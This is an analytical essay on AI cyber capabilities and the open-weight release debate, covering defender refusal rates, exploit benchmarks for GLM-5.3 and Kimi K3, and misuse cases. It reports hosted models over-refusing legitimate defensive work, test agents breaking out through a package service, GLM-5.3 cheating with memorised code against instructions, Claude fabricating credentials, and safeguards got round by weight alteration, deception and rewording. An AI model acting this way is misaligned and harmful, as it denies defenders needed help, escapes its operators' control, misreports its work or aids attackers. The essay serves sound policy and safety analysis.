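Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Users who said they were authorised, or on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers reworded those requests without the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

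The true refusal rates are probably lower. The researchers' program searched the answers for set phrases and counted any match as a refusal. The phrases included warnings that something "could be used for" harm, so a model could explain a piece of malware in full, add a warning, and still count as having refused. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, compared with the program's 50%. The researchers describe their figures as upper bounds. They also treated every request from the contest as defensive, including one for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, though such a program works equally well on somebody else's network.

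Campbell and most of the others work at Scale AI, which signed the enlarged industry statement. A more important limitation is that they tested no requests from attackers, so they could not measure how much misuse the same safeguards prevented. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that these results come from one benchmark and do not estimate how much access defenders have overall. It also notes that users who say they are authorised have not proved their role. An attacker can type the same sentence, so a safeguard that relaxed in response would be nearly useless.

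The zero for log analysis is striking because Hugging Face could not get hosted models to analyse its log. That log was full of real attack material, which a student's question about searching a log file usually doesn't include. Averages over short questions may therefore miss the refusals that do the most harm in an emergency.

The one figure for a newer model comes from *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security operations in two or three runs out of five. Five runs give only a rough estimate, and the paper's example is a refusal to search for unknown flaws in a real target, a task where defenders and attackers are hardest to tell apart.

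Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, suggests reporting how often models refuse approved defensive work and how long authorised defenders wait for access to the best tool. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes military planning software, and he acknowledges the company's commercial interest in the access rules. Refusal rates and waiting times would still be more useful than anything published so far, especially alongside the share of attackers' requests that the same safeguards blocked.

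### Better safeguards and vetted versions

Developers can change what their models refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of its topic or the user's stated intentions. The criteria are how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically difficult the task is, how much it helps defence and how often legitimate users need it. Hugging Face's request would probably have passed, because a timeline of a past attack contributes little to carrying out another.

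This works less well for a request to write an exploit that proves a flaw is serious. The defender and the attacker want the same program, so the developer has to find out who is asking. Anthropic responded by offering vetted defenders Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but lacks the same safeguards, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. If responders can get such a version in time, the complaint about refusals applies to the public versions but mostly not to managed access.

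Defenders have difficulty getting access in time. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, said that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified path to access. OpenAI already had its programme for vetted defenders, so her point is stronger if she meant a path that opens during an emergency. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face incident, argues on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that teams should test an open-weight model before they need one and should not rely on an exception process as a fallback.

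Ondrejka would give qualified defenders verified access, log what they do with it and add emergency enrolment for major incidents. He concedes that an intruder could steal a vetted user's credentials. Even with a perfect programme, responders to a break-in would still have to send their evidence to another company.

### Attackers without substitutes

Whether "the attackers who matter" have substitutes depends on which attackers are meant. It is plausible that sophisticated attackers do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. The second developer's model also completed the 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten attempts.

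The risk from opportunistic attackers is harder to dismiss. Saxe's point about penetration tests applies to skilled teams, not to people who could not break into anything without help. When an interviewer asked Baloo for the strongest case against her position, she named this group. She said a capable model makes years of accumulated knowledge easy to use, so many more people could carry out sophisticated attacks. She acknowledged that access controls can raise attackers' costs and buy time.

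*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an experiment in which a model found none of nine bugs when it worked alone and all nine when it had assistance. The paper considers the objection that this supports restriction, because a typical attacker without the frontier model would have nothing. It grants that restrictions gain time but calls the objection too narrow. The objection still seems right about people who cannot supply the assistance themselves, at least until someone more skilled packages it for them.

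One reply is that opportunistic attackers already have many models to choose from. The security vendor ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders labelled "guardrail-free", and people downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. SecureWorld reports these figures with a warning about vendors' interests. The data also does not show who downloaded the models or how good the models are, and a weak model is a poor substitute for a frontier one even if it never refuses.

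Saxe replies that the feared wave of attacks has not come. AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for years, he writes, and attackers have not transformed their operations with them. He adds that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly describe AI improving existing tactics in their threat reports. This is fair evidence about the tools attackers had up to 1 July 2026, when he wrote, but much weaker evidence about the models developers were withholding, since withholding them may partly explain why attackers had not used them. That same month, Forlini notes, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack.

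### Many defenders with little time

Defenders outnumber attackers, but they also have far more to look after, and their numbers only help if they can act on a model's findings. Saxe himself writes that security staff have no time for anything beyond the most obvious risks. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, announced a month off from reviewing vulnerability reports because the volume had become overwhelming.

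A model that finds flaws can make this worse. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, every frontier model tested had a false-positive rate of 10% to 50% when it searched source code, and somebody has to check each false alarm by hand. Running an open-weight model locally adds more work because, according to Schmalbach, it requires computing power, an isolated workspace for hostile files, access controls and a tested way to load the logs. Hugging Face, an AI company with its own infrastructure, was unusually well placed to do this during a break-in.

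Baloo answers that organisations short of staff need AI the most. A large company can make up for a missing tool by assigning more people, but a small one cannot, so restriction widens the gap between them. This is a strong argument against reserving good models for big companies. However, it supports cheap hosted access more than open weights, because small organisations often lack the hardware to run a model themselves.

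Control over the code gives defenders only a limited advantage. Checking software before release does not protect the old software that organisations already run, and much of what they run belongs to somebody else. OpenAI had the research model, the computing power and control of its own test environment, but its agents found the flaw in the package service, which came from another company, JFrog, before it did. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to agents using the service as a message board and a route into the network, and they let the test continue. OpenAI did not report using its own models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws until after the intrusion. This is consistent with Saxe's view that what matters is who adopts a capability, how, and how fast.

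### From wider access to open weights

Even if all four premises are true, they support a narrower conclusion than the one in the industry statement. Saxe uses them to argue for making hosted models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. For open weights, he adds a separate argument that if American companies abandon the open-weight market, much of the democratic world's infrastructure will likely run on models that Beijing indirectly controls. He accepts that stronger American open weights would give attackers more capability to use unobserved, but he considers dependence on China the greater risk.

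The statement bases its conclusion that governments should not prohibit open weights directly on defenders' need for comparable models, but hosted access could meet much of that need. The best reasons for wanting the weights are more specific, such as needing to keep evidence in-house or, as Ondrejka points out, to work on a classified network that cannot connect to a hosted service.

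## The argument that open release arms attackers

The companies that signed the industry statement admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Opponents of open release build their case on that admission:

1. A developer cannot recall published weights.
2. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody monitors what they do with it.
3. Release adds attackers who had no substitute.
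4. Nobody can undo some of the harm that these attackers do.
5. Developers should therefore not release sufficiently capable models openly.

Almost everyone agrees that published weights stay public, but people disagree about how many attackers a release adds and which models are "sufficiently capable". The conclusion also depends on the additional harm outweighing the benefits, a premise its supporters often leave unstated.

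### From a forecast to a particular model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an early version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that a company can monitor or withdraw a model it controls, but can't do so once it has released a model without controls. He worried mainly about the larger open models to come. His main example was biology, where he saw a substantial risk that within two or three years models could give people trying to make biological weapons the steps they were missing.

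In September 2026 Anthropic applied this argument to an existing model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in. They argue that models comparable to Mythos Preview are now available to everyone, which ends the head start that Anthropic had tried to give defenders. They criticise Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

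Anthropic's requests are milder than the fifth step of the argument. It wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and developers to put safeguards around advanced cyber capabilities, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. But safeguards on published weights don't last, so it is hard to see how a developer could meet the second request for long without keeping the weights private.

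Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it gains if customers or governments see open-weight rivals as dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic is also preparing to go public. OpenAI has a similar interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning in August about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills. However, OpenAI also signed the enlarged industry statement in favour of open weights.

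### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai itself said that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the standards agency NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI put the model about four months behind the US frontier on an aggregate of its cyber benchmarks. Kumari points out that the US models compared included some available only to vetted users.

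Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. The main one was ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit (UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The flaws came from one component of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic also ran 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark. In each, the model had to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none. Tom's Hardware reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero.

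Benchmarks don't measure what a person can do with a model's help, so Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and turned previously unknown browser flaws into a working exploit. In another, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about known flaws. It produced a working exploit after eight hours, which took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The work was done in isolated environments, and Anthropic told the browser's maintainer about the new flaws.

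Irregular, a security research firm, tested longer attacks, in which a model has to get into a simulated network and work through several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had solved no scenario of this kind. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of an attack but then failed to build on that progress.

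Z.ai's own figures compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen report these figures but caution that nobody has independently verified them.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits, ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Multi-stage attacks | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar but not identical test |
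| Finding and confirming flaws, CyberGym | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

Anthropic's 50 in 410 is about 12%, so Z.ai's 54.4% on a test of the same name must come from a different way of scoring or running it. The ExploitBench figures can therefore be compared only within each of the two rows.

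### What the numbers can bear

The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show that either model is better. If the two models were equally good and each attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The test therefore supports Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is roughly level with Mythos Preview at this task. The internal benchmark is weaker evidence because it rests on four successes against six. The zeros are also less conclusive than they look, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time would score zero on 100 tasks about 5% of the time.

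GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos Preview, a model announced in April. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, and a company has little reason to invent such an unflattering result. GLM-5.3 has therefore caught up with the model that first worried Anthropic, but not with the models that vetted defenders had by the autumn.

Memory may account for some of the success. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 reproduced code it remembered from training even though Irregular had told it not to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such scores are therefore a poor guide to how the model would do against a flaw nobody has written about. This is less reassuring for organisations that have not installed last year's patches,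 because attackers can use an exploit whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

None of these tests measured harm. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw to exploit, and a working exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker still has to reach a target that uses the vulnerable software, avoid notice, and turn the access into money or intelligence. Irregular's scenarios cover more of these steps, and GLM-5.3 failed ten of the 13. Anthropic ran its sessions with its own researchers, who presumably knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result. A beginner would probably achieve less in the same 20 minutes. The $20.40 price covers only one successful session.

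Still, readers don't have to trust Anthropic to accept that anyone can now download a model that sometimes builds complete exploits by itself. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published a further evaluation on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits to be more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

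### How long the safeguards last

GLM-5.3 does have safeguards. It refused a plainly malicious request in Anthropic's tests, and on sets of harmful requests it refused more than 90%. Anthropic then tried several simple ways around the refusals, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time. One of them was to alter the weights so that the model mostly stopped refusing. The team had no previous experience with the technique and spent about $4,400 on computing, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. Refusals fell to around 3% and 2% on two of three benchmarks, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. (Tom's Hardware gives 6% for the altered model, perhaps from a different benchmark or an average.)

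Anthropic says the same attacks failed against its safeguarded Claude models. This has to be true of altering the weights, since nobody outside the company has Claude's weights. The other techniques allow a fairer comparison, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and an attacker trying to get past Claude's safeguards would look for techniques that suit Claude.

Z.ai could have trained stronger refusals, but they would have made only a limited difference. In its report on the earlier model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI had already observed that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

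SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in capability on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to the design company ZURB. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the riskiest.

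That lesson is right, but the comparison is weaker evidence about open weights than it seems. SaferAI used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, where the company could have blocked the requests and evidently didn't. SaferAI therefore measured a difference between two developers' policies for hosted models. The result for Opus 4.7 also somewhat supports the other side of the dispute, because the hosted model blocked SaferAI from finishing legitimate safety work, much as other hosted models had refused requests from Hugging Face's responders.

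Default safeguards may still put off casual abusers, as Commey argues. GLM-5.3's safeguards offered this protection only briefly, because several developers released altered versions within days of the launch. An abuser could then download one without spending $4,400 or knowing how to modify models. Tom's Hardware notes that many people want such versions for authorised security testing. Hardware is still a barrier for casual abusers, though a lower one for the smaller Flash version. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, about ten times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. A criminal can rent suitable machines, but renting costs money and leaves records with the company that owns them.

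### Misuse of hosted and open models

The best-documented case of attackers using a frontier model involved a hosted model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made things up, for example claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, which slowed the operators down.

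Hosting did not keep a frontier model from a hostile state, as people who favour open weights can fairly point out, but it did let Anthropic notice the campaign in mid-September 2025. The company spent about ten days working out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, and warned affected organisations. With an open-weight model, there would have been no accounts to ban, and the victims would have had to detect the intrusion themselves. How much monitoring helps depends on whether the developer acts on what it sees, and OpenAI failed to act on the early alert about its own agents.

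In October 2026, CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported that attackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights and also sells hosted access. If the attackers ran their own copy, the case fits the second premise, because no developer could have seen the activity or stopped it. If they used DeepSeek's service, the case is more like GTG-1002. Either way, the number of countries does not measure marginal risk.

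Published reports probably understate how common misuse of open-weight models is relative to misuse of hosted ones, so comparing the number of known cases on each side would be misleading. The public knows about GTG-1002 in such detail because Anthropic held the records of what the operators asked for and what Claude did. When attackers run a model on their own machines, investigators have to infer its use from whatever traces they find. The size of the understatement cannot be estimated, and missing evidence does not prove that many attacks have gone undetected.

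The GTG-1002 case also suggests why capability tests matter. In 2025, a state-backed group used Claude and risked being watched by an American company, most likely because Claude was better than the open-weight models it could have downloaded and run unobserved. As open-weight models improve, such a group gives up less by avoiding hosted services, and the developers of hosted models can no longer observe the attackers they are best placed to study.

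### Attackers with no other tool

Before GLM-5.3 was released in August 2026, someone without an invitation to use Mythos could jailbreak a public hosted model or download GLM-5.2, which scored zero on Anthropic's internal exploit tasks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already described GLM-5.2 as lowering the barrier to entry for attackers, and GLM-5.3 plainly lowers it further for anyone who can run it.

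Nobody knows how many people crossed the lower barrier. Finding out would require a study of what unskilled people can do with and without the model, but the tests of GLM-5.3 compare models with each other. The third premise is plausible because a person who cannot write an exploit may be able to rent a server or buy a ready-made tool from other criminals. But the effect could be small if most crime continues to rely on stolen passwords and unpatched machines, which attackers can exploit without a frontier model.

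Marginal risk also changes after each release. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, a second open-weight model of the same strength gives attackers little they don't already have. An American company could use this to defend publishing one, and the reasoning is sound for that single decision. But if the same reasoning is applied to every release, it permits any increase in capability that comes in small steps, because each model adds little to the one before. A developer would have to measure the harm from the whole series of releases, which no single developer controls.

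For the same reason, one company or country will find it hard to act on the argument's conclusion. Anthropic kept its weights private, but Z.ai published its own within months. Supporters of restriction can reply that those months were useful because Anthropic's vetted partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. This reply defends restriction as a way to gain time, so its strength depends on how long the delay lasts and how many of those vulnerabilities are fixed.

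### What nobody can take back

A developer cannot take back published weights, and anyone who holds them can keep training the model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. With that training, scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed faster than it expected. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 safe to publish in June from its test results was judging only the abilities it had then. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's work, but those who could include states, and a developer has no good way to test before release what others will later make of its model.

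However, a given copy of a model becomes less useful to attackers as defenders find and repair the flaws it can detect, and as newer defensive tools appear. An old model could still remain dangerous for years to software that nobody updates.

Whether the harm can be reversed is a separate question, and the answer varies widely. A company with good backups can recover from ransomware in days or weeks, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again or bring back a patient who died because a hospital's systems were down. The premise that the harm is irreversible is strongest in biology. An engineer can fix a program once and send the patch to every computer that runs it, while a new pathogen may spread for months before there is a vaccine, which then has to be given to each person separately. Amodei's 2023 example therefore still matters, even though most of the evidence since then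 concerns software.

Irreversibility is usually a reason to wait, because a developer that holds a model back today can still publish it next year. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If a small hospital loses its patients' records through a flaw that a model available only to vetted users would have found, publishing the weights later does not help those patients. Fasano and colleagues themselves say that GLM-5.3's capabilities can benefit defenders. Graphistry, a security analytics company, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work.

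The argument needs a threshold for "sufficiently capable", and its supporters have not agreed on one. If the phrase means able to build a complete exploit unaided, GLM-5.3 already qualifies, and the rule would forbid releasing an American equivalent that adds almost nothing to what attackers can already download. If it means clearly more capable than the best open-weight model available, the threshold rises each time a developer who ignores the rule releases a better model. Biology allows a firmer threshold than software does, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people, and preventing one depends much less on every defender having the weights.

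## How long restriction keeps a capability from attackers

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which built complete browser exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. For that one skill, the restriction delayed access by about four months for anyone able to run a large model. The value of that delay depends on what attackers could already do without either model.

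### Marginal risk and its baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) assesses the marginal risk of releasing a model openly, which is the harm from deliberate misuse that the release adds compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. By this measure, a model that repeats Wikipedia's explanation of a pathogen adds almost no risk, even if its answers look alarming.

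Their assessment has six steps, which they tried out on the use of AI to find software flaws.

| Step | What the analyst has to work out | Their answer for finding flaws, in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups and states |
| Existing risk | How much danger there is without open models | Attackers already had automated search tools, some of them free, and need only one flaw |
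| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Several layers of protection; rewards for people who report flaws |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of attackers succeeding with one |
| Ease of defence | How defenders could respond | They can run the same tools and know their own systems better |
| Uncertainty | What the analysis takes for granted | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

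On this basis they judged the marginal risk low. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images easy for non-experts to produce and the software could run on a phone. Several of the 25 co-authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they state their assumptions, so readers can check them against later events. The assumption about access is now the least accurate. In 2026 a hosted model may refuse to examine malware for an unvetted defender, while an attacker runs GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed.

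The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights also depends on the baseline. Suppose extortionists would do $100 million of damage a year if the developer kept the model private, $104 million if it offered the model as a hosted service, and $110 million if it published the weights (these figures are invented). Publishing then has a marginal risk of $10 million compared with secrecy, but only $6 million compared with hosting. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since their safeguards fail too. Publishing adds less risk over hosting when those safeguards are weaker.

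When they applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also admit that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of restricting it.

### Five routes to a substitute

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get a similar ability another way. For most attackers, the hardest way is to develop a comparable model themselves, which takes chips, money and expertise that states and large companies have but criminals usually lack. Stealing the weights is faster if it succeeds, and it gives the thief the model's full capability with nobody monitoring its use.

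An attacker can also copy a hosted model's behaviour by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. The copy learns only from the answers the hosted model gives. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is so far behind American models at building exploits. If so, refusals on hosted models hinder copying as well as direct misuse.

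Resold access takes less skill. An ordinary account holder passes on other people's requests, so the developer no longer knows who is asking, though it can still see the requests and close the account. Finally, attackers can just wait, since a rival may release a comparable model.

Restricting a model may delay attackers only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a hosted model, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore delayed attackers by a few weeks at most if they were willing to risk using a monitored service and could get past its safeguards.

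Much hacking does not require a frontier model, and withholding Mythos Preview did nothing to prevent it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes how a young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS, which obtained his working files, found that he often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. He claimed to be testing the companies' security with permission. The two models together flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got what he wanted by rewording the requests. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. According to CyberScoop, the security company XBOW similarly found that mid-range models, including GLM-5.2, perform strongly at many hacking tasks.

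### Measuring the lag

Researchers can measure the release of open-weight models better than any other route by which attackers gain a capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the results. It counted the best model of any kind as not clearly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

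Open models lagged closed models by four months on average, or by six months if catching up means the open model's central estimate must be higher than the closed model's. The average gap in scores was eight points (90% interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer than estimated. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies do not always release their best models. The second reason matters a great deal for restriction, because the estimate leaves out the models that developers withhold.

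AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cybersecurity skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technical novice level to that of experts with more than ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, which require a model to sustain a long attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

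A later estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
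| CAISI, September 2026 | Several cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Several cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag for the same model differ by two or three months. The difference could come from their benchmarks or from their rules for when one model has caught up with another. Changing the rule alone moved Epoch AI's general estimate by two months. The estimates support a lag of several months, but they are too rough to show whether it is growing or shrinking by a month or two.

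A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. At that pace, a model only a few months behind can be much weaker. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

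### The Kimi K3 assessment

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment on 23 July.

On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%. The benchmark grades 16 abilities, TechInformed explains, starting with reaching the faulty code and ending with arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run anything. Kimi K3 reached that last stage in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest closed models. Its 32% is therefore entirely partial credit. (Partial credit probably also explains why Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was so much higher than Anthropic's.)

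The institutes also gave Kimi K3 the 32-step simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how often. The simulated network was also easier to attack than real networks usually are because, according to TechInformed, it had a deliberate way in, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alerts.

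CAISI calls the results preliminary and notes that the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. The results therefore compare the models' maximum capabilities, and a criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of the offensive work. In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack, though it solved none of the hardest set of tasks.

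The result that looked most reassuring was that an open-weight model produced no complete exploit in 41 tasks, but that model was the best open-weight model for only a few weeks, until GLM-5.3 came out.

### Finding a flaw and making use of it

Two security companies have published results that seem to conflict. One of them, Aisle, tested whether small open-weight models could detect flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Aisle's head of information security argues against restricting access. According to *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, all eight models detected a memory flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. One of those models costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The models also suggested ways to exploit the flaw, which is much easier than building a working exploit.

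Aisle had shown the models the relevant code, which removes most of the work of finding a flaw. FreeBSD contains millions of lines, and anyone searching all of them has to decide where to look and which suspicions to pursue. Spotting a flaw in a short extract also proves little unless the same model doesn't flag sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them dangerously flawed, and a model always spots the flaw but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one.

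Aisle's result still matters, because ordinary software can split a program into pieces and feed them to a model one at a time. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested roughly this combination of software and model in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They work at Hacktron, which sells software that directs AI models to search for flaws. They gave eight models the whole code of Fider, a small web application whose maintainers had already repaired 15 flaws. GPT-5.5 found all seven of the most serious ones, DeepSeek V4 found six and GLM-5.2 found five. Every open-weight model missed a critical flaw that let outsiders take over accounts without logging in, but so did two of Anthropic's models.

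The software around the model mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.5 scored 89% with Hacktron's software but 49% with OpenAI's own coding tool, lower than DeepSeek V4 with Hacktron's software (69%). Hacktron stands to benefit from that finding, and the test covered only one small application. Pedhapati and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are three to six months behind.

In autumn 2026 Hacktron also reported that frontier models had adapted an exploit to new targets, while the open-weight models it tested had not. An exploit that works on one version of a program often fails on another because it relies on details such as where the program stores data in memory, so adapting it takes more than recognising the original flaw. Jaiswal shows in *Breaking into PostHog* how useful such skill is to an attacker. He had Claude write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in V8 and used it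 to break into a machine at the software company PostHog that had access to its live database. He then used the same exploit to evaluate open-weight models.

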